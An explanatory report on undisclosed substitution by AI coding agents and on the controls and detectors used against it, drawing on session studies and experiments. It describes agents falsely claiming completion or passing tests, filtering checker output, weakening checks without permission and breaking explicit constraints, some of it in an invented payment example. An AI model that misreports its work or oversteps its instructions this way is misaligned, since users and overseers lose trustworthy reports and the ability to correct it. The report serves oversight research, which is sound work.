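# Deviation reporting and oversight controls for autonomous coding agents

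## Undisclosed substitution and the controls used against it

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work for a user. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands until the model produces a closing message. Two widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Such agents sometimes do something other than what the user asked and report the task as done. People who run them have five main controls against this. They can require the agent to report every departure from the instruction, monitor its actions and code changes, require approval before irreversible commands, save earlier states so they can restore them, and deny the agent access to the passwords and keys of live systems.

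### How a coding agent works

The model only produces text, and a surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to run. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the text and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a message, which ends the turn. That message may be one sentence long, even though the main product of the turn is often the code on the user's machine.

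Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same cycle as gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The agent can run any command that the user could run from the command line. It can run the tests, and it can also delete a directory or alter a database if the user's account has permission.

Every session leaves a trajectory, the full record of its messages, commands, outputs and, where the tool keeps it, the model's reasoning. It also leaves a diff, the line-by-line difference between the code before and after the agent's work. Claude Code saves the session to a file on the user's machine, so users can usually read what happened. Few do, mostly because a user who checked every command would save little time by delegating. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that developers rarely follow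 each action, and that many hand over a task and come back to a work report, the agent's account to the user of what it did and found. An agent that resumes the job in a later session depends on the same sort of account.

### What counts as undisclosed substitution

A departure is any difference between the instruction or agreed plan and what the agent did, whether or not it was justified. Departures are ordinary because instructions have gaps and tools break. Undisclosed substitution is the narrower case in which the agent does something other than what the user asked and does not say so.

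In an invented example, the owner of an online shop asks an agent to add card payments to the checkout. The owner names the payment library (a package of ready-made code) to use and forbids any change to the database schema, the layout of the tables and columns that store the shop's orders. The library fails to install, so the agent writes its own replacement, a few hundred lines long. The replacement needs somewhere to record whether a charge went through, so the agent adds a column to the orders table. It then runs the project's tests, which check that a customer can pay and that the order then shows as paid, and they pass. In its work report, the agent writes, "Done. Card payments now work at checkout and all tests pass."

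That report omits two departures from the instructions. Writing a replacement might have been a sensible response to the failed installation, but adding the column broke an explicit prohibition. The owner still believes that the shop's payments run on code that specialists maintain and patch. If another program reads the orders table and expects the old layout, it may fail a week later, with nothing to connect the failure to the agent's session.

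An unfaithful claim is a statement in a work report that the records contradict or do not support. "Done" is unfaithful here because the trajectory shows a failed installation and an altered table. The rest of the report is true, so a reader who checked only the specific statements about payments and tests would find nothing wrong.

With small changes, the story would no longer be one of undisclosed substitution. If the library installs and the agent uses it, but the new code passes amounts in pounds where the library expects pence, the agent has made an honest mistake, because it attempted what the owner asked. If the agent writes the replacement and alters the table, but opens its report with both facts, that is a disclosed departure. The altered table still breaks the instruction, but the owner can now reject the work. If the agent follows the instruction exactly but reports that it tested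 refunds when no refund test ran, the report contains an unfaithful claim, but the work contains no substitution.

Some research on coding agents categorizes these failures differently. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has separate categories for breaking an explicit constraint, going beyond the stated scope, misreading what the developer wanted, writing faulty code and misreporting one's own work, and one episode can carry several labels. The payment example would probably count as both constraint violation and misreporting, so counting either label alone would not give the number of undisclosed substitutions.

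The closest published definition comes from Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, who study agents that meet an obstacle, such as a broken tool, and conceal it. Let *g* be the user's goal, *τ* the trajectory and *R* the final report. A function Φ returns 1 if the goal appears to have succeeded and 0 if it does not. What they call agentic upward deception occurs when

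Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*)

which is possible only when the report points to success and the trajectory to failure. The inequality contains no term for motive, and Guo and colleagues do not assume that the agent has learned a malicious policy. They also count an agent as honest if it fabricates or simulates something and makes that plain to the user.

In the payment example, the result depends on how *g* is defined. If the goal is "card payments work at checkout", the trajectory scores 1 and the inequality fails. If the goal also includes the named library and the ban on schema changes, the trajectory scores 0 and the case meets the definition. Anyone checking for substitution therefore needs the full instruction, not just a summary of its purpose. The definition is also broader than undisclosed substitution in one respect, because it covers an agent that fails and claims success without substituting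 anything for the missing work.

Distinguishing a mistake from a concealed failure requires more than one record. *DecepEval* (2026), a set of test tasks for deception in agents, compares the agent's code changes, the results of tests it could see, and its final report. It then uses hidden tests to check whether the code is correct. An agent whose code fails only the hidden tests may have made an honest mistake, but one that saw a test fail and reported a pass had evidence in its own trajectory that the report was false.

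Passing tests do little to rule out an undisclosed substitution. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds test cases around this problem by planting five behaviour changes in a software project without changing its documentation. A planted change qualifies only if the project's existing tests still pass and a new test of the documented behaviour fails. One of the paper's illustrations replaces exact matching of answers with similarity of meaning, so the score keeps its name but measures something different. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) describes a real counterpart to the payment story. Agents that had to deliver a reusable component library sometimes put the tested behaviour in a demonstration page instead, left the library unused or missing, and handed the work over as a complete library.

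### Five controls, by timing and by dependence on the agent

The five controls differ in when they act and in whether they still work if the agent does not cooperate.

| Control | When it acts | Does it depend on the agent's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding production credentials | Before the session starts | No |
| Checkpoints | Saved before the action, used after it | No, if software saves them automatically |
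| Approval of actions | Immediately before each action | No, if the harness holds the action until the answer comes |
| Monitoring | During the session or after it | No for commands and diffs; partly for the model's written reasoning |
| Deviation report | Usually after the work | Yes, entirely |

A production credential is a password, key or token that gives access to the live system and its data. If the agent in the example has only the password to a test copy of the shop's database, it adds the extra column to the copy and the customers' orders don't change. But the home-made payment code still reaches the live shop as soon as someone who trusts the report releases it.

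A checkpoint is a saved state of files, a machine or a database to which the user can return the work. Claude Code copies each file before editing it so that the user can rewind. Anthropic notes that these checkpoints cover only file changes and cannot undo actions on databases or deployments. Rewinding the example would remove the replacement code but leave the column in place, unless someone had saved the database separately. Checkpoints may also go unused when the agent reports only "Done", because the user may see no reason to rewind.

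Approval works through a permission prompt, a request for a person to approve one action before it runs. In manual mode, Claude Code shows the command with a short description and waits. The owner could refuse the command that alters the orders table. The other prompts, for a new file and a test run, would look like ordinary progress, and the owner would probably not notice the library. An action classifier, a model that allows or blocks each proposed action, can replace the person. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive terminal sessions start in this mode by default.

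Two numbers describe how well such a check works. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions it blocks. It is easy to bring the miss rate to zero by blocking everything, or the false-alarm rate to zero by allowing everything. Because harmless actions are far more common than dangerous ones, a low false-alarm rate can still mean many interruptions. For example, if 10 of 1,000 proposed actions are dangerous, a check with a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 5% lets 2 dangerous actions run and blocks about 50 harmless ones.

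In monitoring, a person or a second model reads the trajectory or the diff and compares it with the instruction. In the payment example, the diff may be enough because it contains no use of the named library. It also shows the change to the table if the agent made that change through a file in the project. The harness records commands and code changes whether or not the agent discloses them, so these records deserve more weight than the model's written reasoning, which is the agent's own text. A monitor that runs during the session can interrupt the change to the table, while one that runs afterwards can only report it to the owner.

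A deviation report requires the agent to state each departure, the reason for it and the evidence for it. In the example, it would list the failed installation with its error message, the agent's own replacement and the new column. Of the five controls, it takes the fewest resources and most directly gives the owner the missing information. Its weakness is that the same model that left two departures out of the work report also writes the deviation report, so a reviewer who wants assurance must compare the deviation report with the diff.

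### Written rules and enforced blocks

The demand for a deviation report and the ban on schema changes are both written instructions, in a prompt or repository file, that the agent can read but that nothing enforces. Many projects keep such rules in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes these files, for Claude Code, as "context, not enforced configuration". The wording of a rule affects how reliably the agent follows it. Long files reduce adherence, and the model may choose arbitrarily between conflicting rules. When the harness condenses a long session into a summary, it can also drop detailed instructions that the user typed early in the conversation. An agent can therefore break a rule without deliberately disobeying it, because the rule is only one of many pieces of text that influence its output.

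An enforced block is a restriction that software outside the agent applies regardless of what the agent decides. In Claude Code, a user can list tools and commands to deny, and the harness checks the list before anything runs. According to Anthropic, instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the harness allows. A denial overrides any permission that covers the same command, even in the mode that skips permission prompts. Below the harness, the operating system can use a sandbox to confine a command, and everything that command starts, to certain files and network addresses. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, this boundary holds even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. The University of Vermont cautions in its guidance that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other.

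A better-worded rule makes compliance more likely, whereas a block makes the action impossible within the limits of what it covers. A block that matches the text of a command applies only to the forms it describes, and Anthropic does not treat it as a security boundary around the program. In the payment example, a database account without permission to alter tables would be more robust, because the schema change would fail however the agent attempted it.

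The instruction about the library is much harder to enforce. Software can check that the project lists the library as a dependency, but the agent can list it and still use its own code instead. Blocking an action can also lead to a substitution. An agent that is not allowed to alter the table faces an obstacle much like the failed installation, and may store the payment status in some other way that the owner did not ask for. The owner will again find out only if the work report mentions it or someone reads the diff.

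### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence on these controls comes from studies of real sessions, controlled experiments, operators' data and incident reports.

Session studies use the trajectories of developers at work, so the tasks and the annoyances are real. Their main weakness is that they can miss breakdowns. Tang and colleagues count a breakdown only when the developer objects in the conversation, so they miss cases where the developer quietly repairs the code or never notices the problem. This is a serious gap for studying undisclosed substitution, because developers can't object to a substitution they don't notice. Yang and colleagues address part of the problem by checking sampled reports against the records, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the sampled reports. Their sessions come from public repositories whose developers chose to share their logs, and sessions on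 private company code may be different.

In a controlled experiment, the researchers set the obstacle themselves, so they know what an honest report would contain. They can also run the same task with and without a given control, which makes this the best design for showing that the control caused a difference. However, the results may not apply to other agents or tasks. Ma and colleagues studied two agents on one task, in 18 runs, which does not show how common the behaviour is elsewhere. Models also change quickly, so a finding about last year's agents may not hold for their successors.

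Operators' data are figures that a company publishes about agents it runs or sells. They can describe actual use and cover far more activity than any academic study. But the company decides what to count and what to release, and outsiders can rarely repeat the count. A miss rate is especially hard to establish this way, because the company has to find the dangerous actions that its own check missed.

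Incident reports describe single failures, such as the PocketOS deletion. One good report is enough to establish that a failure can happen, and it may also show which safeguard was missing. It can't show how often the failure happens, because nobody writes up the sessions in which an agent had access to the same credential and nothing went wrong. The report also often comes from a party to the dispute, either the customer who lost the data or the company that supplied the tool.

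## What records of real sessions show about agents' reports

Most of the evidence on how agents report their work in ordinary use comes from one collection of logs, described in *SWE-chat* (2026). The logs come from developers who work in public repositories and have installed Entire.io, an open-source tool that records their sessions with a coding agent and links each session to the resulting code. By September 2026 the collection had grown to 11.6 million logged events from more than 700 repositories. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, counted 5,851 sessions in the release they used, 82.9% of them from Claude Code.

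Four research groups have used these logs to examine agents' reports, and one of them built on another's annotations. Agreement between their findings is therefore weaker evidence than agreement across four separate datasets would be. The developers who volunteer their logs are also probably early adopters.

### What developers object to

Tang and colleagues had the largest sample, 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. About 5,800 of these came from SWE-chat, where developers direct an agent from the command line. The rest came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, and mostly involved agents inside a code editor.

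The researchers had a language model, GPT-5.4, read each whole session and list the episodes in which the developer corrected or rejected something, with supporting quotations. In a second pass, the model discarded the episodes that the quotations did not support, which left 16,118 of 29,896. Often, the discarded episodes were ones in which the model had concluded that an agent skipped work, though the work could have happened outside the visible chat. Two people then checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. The model also sorted the episodes into types, and its labels matched those of human experts in 84% of a sample of 100.

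Inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,600. This is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how many sessions had inaccurate reports. In one episode, a developer asked the agent to re-check, item by item, that a task was finished and that the feature worked. The agent answered that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error, because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

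Violations of an explicit constraint were even more common, at 38.33% of episodes. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to. One turned a minimal database change into a full migration workflow. The share was 49.49% in command-line sessions and 32.26% in code editors. Tang and colleagues attributed 73.68% of these violations to an agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received, though the model's labels for causes matched the experts' only 72% of the time.

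In 27.56% of the self-reporting episodes, the agent had also broken a constraint, for example by reporting a required condition as met when the log showed otherwise. These episodes, about 1,000 or 6% of the total, are the closest figure in these studies to a count of undisclosed substitutions. The count is rough because it can include cases where an agent misreported a failure without substituting anything, such as claiming to have produced a file it never wrote, and it leaves out substitutions that nobody noticed.

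Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell, while the shares of episodes involving inaccurate self-reporting and constraint violation rose. Because episodes became less frequent overall, the rising share of inaccurate self-reporting does not mean that agents misreported more often. That rise is statistically significant across all sessions, but not within either editor or command-line sessions alone. Command-line sessions have a higher share of misreporting than editor sessions (26.66% against 20.36%) and became more common over the period, so part of the rise may come from the change in tools. The rise in the share of constraint violations is significant in both settings.

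Agents seldom corrected themselves. Only 9.33% of episodes had a resolution visible in the log. In 91.49% of those, the agent acted after the developer pushed back, and in 2.99% it corrected itself without pushback. The method makes self-correction look rarer than it is, because an agent that corrects its report before anyone objects produces no episode. In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost effort and trust but the system was not damaged. Tang and colleagues attribute the lack of damage to developers watching and stepping in, and doubt that this protection will hold when agents work longer without supervision.

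### What the false claims consist of

A developer who objects to an agent's claim may be wrong, so Yang and colleagues checked disputed claims against the session records. They started with 1,221 of the self-reporting annotations made by Tang's group and selected 395 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They compared each claim with the original request, commands, outputs and code, and could determine what was wrong with 339. The records did not establish the state of the work for the other 56.

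Two of the researchers independently sorted the claims into eleven subtypes. Their agreement averaged 0.757 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some claims fit more than one subtype, so the counts below add up to more than 339.

| Category | Subtype | Claims | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations (45) | Quantities | 11 | A number conflicts with the record or goes beyond it |
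| | Action history | 13 | The agent misstates whether or when it did something, or what the action changed |
| | Check outcomes | 21 | The output of a check does not support the stated verdict |
| Misattributed evidence (28) | Source | 3 | Information came from somewhere else |
| | Object | 13 | Work on one feature or service appears under another's name |
| | Artifact state | 12 | A result belongs to a different version |
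| Overstated task success (235) | Completeness | 110 | A required part is missing or a problem remains |
| | Condition handling | 71 | The code does not behave as promised in a case that the claim covers |
| | Intermediate results as proof | 56 | A real edit or check does not establish the claimed effect |
| Faulty technical explanations (42) | Causes | 25 | A possible cause appears as an established one |
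| | Technical rules | 17 | The stated rule about a tool or program is wrong |

Overstated success accounts for 69.3% of the 339 claims. In one of these cases, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that sets up the tables and wrote, without confirming it, that this ensured the tables would exist before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server, got the same errors, and challenged the agent. The agent then looked at the routine again and found that it discarded every database command it was supposed to run, because each block of commands began with a comment.

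That was a false claim without a substitution, since the agent attempted the repair that the user wanted. Other cases come closer to substitution. One user wanted an interface card to show the reason for an error, but the agent edited a list on the settings page and reported the change as if it had edited the card. Another agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done." In both cases, the agent did something other than what the user requested and did not mention the difference in its report. The taxonomy classifies the gap between claim and record, not what the agent knew, so it does not distinguish substitution from confusion about which card or repository the user meant.

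Many of the false claims accompany work that the agent did. After pushing a fix, one agent reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on was for the previous version. Another filtered a code checker's output down to a line confirming that the check had run, and reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. Asking whether the check covered the version and conditions in the claim is more useful than asking only whether the agent ran a check, which would miss both problems.

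The proportions in the table cover only false claims that a user challenged and the agent then admitted. Overstated success probably makes up a larger share of these than of all false claims, because users can notice a failed fix more easily than a wrong explanation. A user who restarts a server sees at once that a fix has failed, while a wrong explanation of why an audio component was silent can go unnoticed for months if a workaround restores the sound. The sample also leaves out cases where the agent defended a false claim when challenged, or where the user gave up and closed the session.

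### What a challenged claim costs

Yang and colleagues traced 286 of the admitted cases from the first report of the problem to the last activity that dealt with it. This took a further 4.3 user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded response and execution time on average. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a minority of long cases raised the averages. The 90th percentiles were nine turns and more than 32 minutes.

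The 12.71 minutes cover only the agent's activity, not the time the user spent reading the report, testing the result and writing the objection, so they understate the human effort. They also include repairs to faulty or unfinished work, which the user would have needed even after an honest report. In the repository case, for example, the agent still had to push the changes to the right place after admitting its error. The average is best read as the agent time needed when a user discovers late that the work is unfinished, and it excludes false claims that nobody challenged.

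The researchers also found that 40.28% of 849 user messages in these cases expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 17.90% of 849 messages from other sessions. Leaving out the first challenges lowers the share to 30.71%, which reduces the difference but doesn't eliminate it. The difference can't be attributed to the false reports alone, because people whose software is still broken have reason to be annoyed whatever the agent wrote.

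### How often reports contain false claims

Counting admitted cases cannot give a rate, so Yang and colleagues drew a separate sample that did not depend on anyone complaining. They picked 500 SWE-chat sessions at random, took one work report from each where they could, and kept the 435 that fell within the study's scope. One researcher compared every report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They classified a claim as unfaithful only if there was evidence against it or it made an identifiable assertion that went beyond the records, so the lack of a test was not enough by itself.

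Yang and colleagues' figure of 37.24% represents 162 reports, of which 62 contained one unfaithful claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. Reports with claims that the records could not settle counted as clean unless another claim in them was unfaithful, which lowers the figure. Yang and colleagues say the figure describes their sample and is not an estimate for all of SWE-chat, partly because reports from long sessions with many reports were less likely to be selected.

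A rate estimated from users' complaints would be lower. Even if each of the roughly 3,600 self-reporting episodes in the larger study came from a different session, they would cover at most 18% of its sessions. The two samples differ, since most of the larger one comes from code editors. But users probably also miss many false claims and ignore others, such as a wrong file count, that may not be worth a message.

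Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* uses a much stricter standard. The research group wrote a detailed rubric for "overselling", which it defines as leading a reasonable user to believe that the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly verified than the transcript supports. A language model, Claude Opus 5, applied the rubric to whole transcripts. It could label a case severe only if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching the live system, and it had to answer no if the transcript left this unclear. While refining the rubric, the group had a second model argue against each verdict of severe overselling and reviewed the disagreements by hand.

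By this standard, 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions contained severe overselling. Under a parallel rubric, agents weakened a review or check without the user's permission in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions. These rates are compatible with the 37.24% of sessions that contained a false claim, because they exclude the wrong counts and hasty explanations that make up many such claims. If the 1.8% and 37.24% figures are both sound, at most about one in twenty sessions with a false claim contained severe overselling.

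Transluce also applied the rubrics to its own staff's sessions and found severe overselling in 0.1% of 3,627 and severe weakening of checks in 0.0% of 3,671. Rates from the same judge were more than ten times higher on the public logs. The tasks, models and users all differed, so the comparison does not explain the gap. Another organization's rate might be similarly far from the SWE-chat rate, so a company that wants to know its own rate would have to sample its own sessions.

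These automated counts depend on a model judging claims correctly, and one attempt at this failed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to decide whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules could not classify. They also coded 99 of those claims by hand. The model accepted 67% of the claims and the human coder accepted 36%, and agreement between them was low (kappa = 0.185). One claim that the coder rejected was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched through the test files but never run them. In another session, the agent claimed to have created a pull request (a proposal to merge code) but had only inspected existing work.

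Because of this result, the two researchers drew no conclusion from the model's overall figure of 35.3% for claims that lacked support. That figure is a share of individual claims, while 37.24% is the share of reports with at least one bad claim, so their similarity is accidental and one does not confirm the other.

### What reports leave out

A report can mislead without containing a false statement. Without the word "Done", the report in the payment example would have been true and still hidden both departures. To measure omission, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the final message of each session with the log of the agent's actions. For a log *L* and a report *R*, they defined

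Om(*L*, *R*) = 1 − (number of actions in *L* that some claim in *R* refers to) / (number of actions in *L*)

Across 5,115 sessions, the average omission rate was 0.906, so a report mentioned roughly one action in eleven. Most of that omission is unavoidable, because the median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, and no user wants a list of every file the agent opened. The measure gives opening a file the same weight as altering a customer table, so readers can't use it to judge whether the omitted actions mattered.

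A second test asked how much of the session a reader could reconstruct. A model saw only the report and listed the types of action that it implied, such as reading, writing or running commands. The researchers scored the list with F1, which combines precision (the share of listed items that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that are listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

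The average reconstruction scored 0.202, where 1 is perfect. Reports left out almost as much when the work was good as when it wasn't. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a user can't use a report's level of detail to decide which sessions to inspect.

The content of the claims is more relevant to undisclosed substitution than their number. Of 20,641 claims, 62.7% described an action, 32.0% described an outcome and 5.3% described something the agent had not done. "I did not use the library you named" would belong to the last group. The 5.3% is not a disclosure rate, because an agent can word a disclosure differently. Checking whether a report omits something important requires deciding which facts the user needs and looking for them. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) does this by answering the same questions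 from the report and from the execution record.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured how closely agents followed their plans. In the 2,646 sessions where they could recover a stated plan, the agent abandoned 27.7% of the steps on average. Abandoning a step is often sensible, since an agent that expected a fault in one file may find it in another. How far an agent strayed from its plan did not predict whether a developer later had to change its code (odds ratio 1.00). The plans were also the agent's own, so abandoning one is a departure only if the user had agreed to it.

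The more interesting result concerns how agents describe the work after a change of plan. The researchers wrote the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* as sequences of action types. C(*R*, *X*) is the share of the report's sequence that also occurs, in the same order, in another sequence *X*. They then calculated

Rep = C(*R*, *P*) − C(*R*, *L*)

which is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the work. The median over 2,327 sessions was exactly zero, so reports in general did not lean towards the plan. But the index rose as the work moved away from the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.548. When agents followed their plans, their reports matched the log. When they abandoned most of a plan, their reports looked more like the plan than like the work. Adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences left 95% of the effect in place.

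This is the pattern one would expect if agents sometimes describe what they meant to do as though they had done it. It suggests that a report is least reliable when something unplanned has happened, but the measurement is too coarse to prove that. It uses only six types of action, and a median of four claims per report allows only a few distinct scores. In the payment example, using the named library and writing a replacement would both count as writing code, so the substitution would not affect the index. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not infer intent, and they point out that a report whose sequence resembles the plan can still be right about the outcome.

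### Checking reports against the trajectory

If false claims are common and users miss many of them, a second model could check each report against the records before anyone relies on it. Yang and colleagues built such a tool, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives the full report and the trajectory before it, but nothing the user wrote or did afterwards.

The detector extracts the checkable claims from the report and compares each with the trajectory, guided by the four categories of false claim. It looks for the output behind a reported observation, and checks whether the work behind a completion claim covers everything the user required. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and returns the passage from the report, the evidence and a reason. In the payment example, it would ideally pair "Done" with the user's instruction to use a named library and the record of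 the failed installation. In a real case, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", and the detector flagged the claim because the saved code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button.

The researchers tested the detector on 419 of their randomly sampled reports and scored it against their own annotations. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked it only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They excluded technical failures and claims that the records neither confirmed nor refuted, which left 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

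FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, and the baseline reached 80.42%. Macro-F1 is the plain average of two F1 scores, one for spotting unfaithful claims and one for recognizing faithful ones. Here the two were 88.91% and 97.21%. Averaging them prevents the far more numerous faithful claims from dominating the result, but the easy half still lifts the headline number. Someone who wants to catch false claims should look at the errors themselves, which follow from the published precision and recall:

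| Method | Unfaithful claims caught (of 484) | Unfaithful claims missed | Faithful claims wrongly flagged (of 1,872) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 | 93.06% |
| Baseline | 289 | 195 | 78 | 80.42% |

About one claim in five was unfaithful. FaithDetector missed 13% of those and raised a false alarm on 2.2% of the faithful claims, so roughly one flag in eleven was wrong. Some false alarms came from excessive strictness. In one case, an agent reported that installing a project's packages had created a certain file, as the installation command normally does. The annotators accepted the claim, but the detector flagged it because nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

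The test favours the detector. A single open-ended question is a weak baseline because a model may name the most obvious problem and stop. A plain instruction to check every claim in turn might have closed part of the gap. The design does not show how much the taxonomy contributed. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their annotations and the detector may share errors, in which case a shared mistake would count as a success.

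It is not yet clear whether the detector would help in practice. It needs a strong model to read the whole trajectory for every report, and the researchers leave it to later work to measure how much interruption, false alarms and delay such checks would cause. They recommend the detector as support for a human reviewer, who should look at the evidence behind a flag before acting on it.

It is also limited to testing statements that the agent has made, so it can flag little in a vague report. Yang and colleagues see the same danger in training, where rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would favour those that leave things out. They propose scoring an accurate report above both an exaggerated one and one so hedged that it fails to convey real progress.

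## Experiments on asking agents to report departures

A deviation report makes it harder for an agent to be vague, because the agent has to account for every point in its instructions, including those it would have left out of its work report.

### The design of a deviation report

The agent needs a fixed plan to compare its work against. If it uses its own running plan, it can change the plan halfway through and still truthfully report that it followed the plan. Before the work starts, the user should approve a short numbered list of what the agent must and must not do, and the harness should save the list where the agent cannot edit it. In the payment example, the list would tell the agent to take card payments at the checkout, use the named library, leave the database schema alone, and run the existing tests. The items should keep the user's own wording, since a summary of the goal would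 hide both departures.

The agent must write an entry whenever it skips an item, meets an item by a different method from the one the user named, breaks a prohibition, or does work that no item covers. It must also write one when a required check fails or cannot run. Reading files and trying out ideas should not require entries, because logging every action would make the important ones hard to find. Software can detect some triggers, such as a failed installation or an edit outside the agreed folders, so the harness can require an entry even when the agent has not noticed that one is needed.

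The agent can log a departure and carry on if the user could easily undo the change and no rule forbids it. It should stop and ask before it breaks a prohibition, does something irreversible, touches live data or changes the test of success. It should also stop if it finds the task impossible. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) contains one possible wording for such instructions. The agent's standing instructions end with a list of short principles, each with an identifying code. These principles tell the agent to report impossibility instead of gaming the task, to prefer honest failure to dishonest success, and to stop and say so if it cannot comply. A judge model then labels the sentences in which the agent cites a principle.

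Each entry has six fields. The table fills them in for the payment example, with a few more invented details.

| Field | Entry 1: the library | Entry 2: the database |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Item 2: use the named payment library | Item 3: do not change the database schema |
| What the agent did instead | Wrote a replacement of 340 lines | Nothing yet; it stopped before adding a column to the orders table |
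| Reason | The library needs a newer version of the programming language than the shop uses | The replacement has nowhere to record whether a charge went through |
| Evidence | Command 14 and its error message; the new file in the diff; no test covers refunds or refused cards | The current layout of the orders table; the line of code that has to save the status |
| Reversibility | Easy before release: delete the file. Hard afterwards, when customers' charges depend on it | Easy on a test copy. On the live database, removing the column later would erase the statuses in it |
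| Decision needed | Update the language version, or keep the replacement and have a specialist review it before release | Permit the column, or name another place for the status |

Entry 1 is a log entry and Entry 2 is a question. Some owners would want the agent to stop at the library too, since 340 lines of home-made payment code are a lot of work to throw away. They can add that to the list before the session starts.

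OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, counts it as a form of lying to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models includes honesty about what the model did and did not do, and about its mistakes, among the standards of good professional work. An agent that knew of both departures and reported only "Done" would meet neither standard. Both documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, so experiments are needed to find out how agents actually behave.

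### What a reader can learn from ordinary reports

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, by a group at Tencent, measures how much of a session a reader could reconstruct from the agent's reports. Its benchmark, CTXGAP, uses 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects. In each session, the user took the agent through four stages, telling it to investigate without editing, write a fix, run the tests and report, and finally assess the remaining risk.

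After each stage, a model extracted facts from the trajectory, such as a failed command, a decision or a known risk, and turned a sample of them into questions with reference answers. Another model, reading the session fresh, answered the same questions. In one version, it saw only the user's instructions and the agent's reports so far. In another, it saw the full trajectory, including the agent's reasoning. A judge scored each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 against the reference. The researchers also copied the session at each stage and put the questions to the agent itself, which had to answer without running any commands.

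Because they asked about only some of the facts in each category, they weighted the scores. If a category had *N* eligible facts at some stage and *n* of them became questions, each of those questions had the weight *N*/*n*. Writing Acc for the weighted average score, *T* for the trajectory and *U* for the reports, they defined

Gap = Acc(*T*) − Acc(*U*)

The results cover 4,799 questions.

| Who answered, and from what | Average length of the material (characters) | Score |
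|---|---|---|
| Reader with the latest report only | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| Reader with all the reports | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Reader with everything the terminal displayed | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| Reader with the trajectory, minus the model's reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
| Reader with the full trajectory | 167,389 | 92.7% |
| The agent itself | (its own session) | 93.6% |

The gap between the full trajectory and the reports is 40.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 37.3 to 43.8). The model's reasoning accounts for only 3.7 of those points. Most of what the reports leave out is therefore in the commands and their outputs.

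In the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed that the final fix worked, the gap at the last stage was still 34.8 points, even though the user had just told the agent to assess the remaining risk. In a session on Django, a web framework, the agent worked out that its change could cause a server error on sites with certain customized user accounts. The error would appear when someone changed a password and then opened the site from another device. None of the agent's reports described that condition.

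Other omissions look harmless. One agent temporarily removed its own changes to compare them with the original code, hit an error before any test ran, restored the changes and tried again. Its reports gave only the eventual result, which is probably all that most users would want. To check whether the gap consisted of such minor omissions, the researchers had two models label which questions mattered for supervising the work. The gap was 36.1 points among the questions that both models labeled relevant, though no human supervisor checked those labels.

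The exact size of the gap depends on the questions, which a model wrote and which may have favoured exact file names and commands that few users would care about. Among questions that two models judged not to need such details, the gap was 36.9 points. When a different model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, repeated the whole measurement with its own questions, the gap was 39.8 points. The 37 tasks were not a random selection and included too few hard ones, but the gap across all 76 collected tasks was slightly larger, at 43.8 points. So a large gap seems real, at least for Python repairs of this kind.

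### Why an entry needs evidence

A form could easily produce entries that mention a departure without explaining it. Two people checked whether the reports had mentioned 195 of the facts that the reader had failed to recover. They estimated that 55.4% and 59.2% of the gap came from facts that the reports mentioned in too little detail, and 42.1% and 33.7% from facts that the reports never mentioned. In one case, the report referred to a test with a stand-in database program but did not identify the two scripts that the agent had written for the test or explain what they did.

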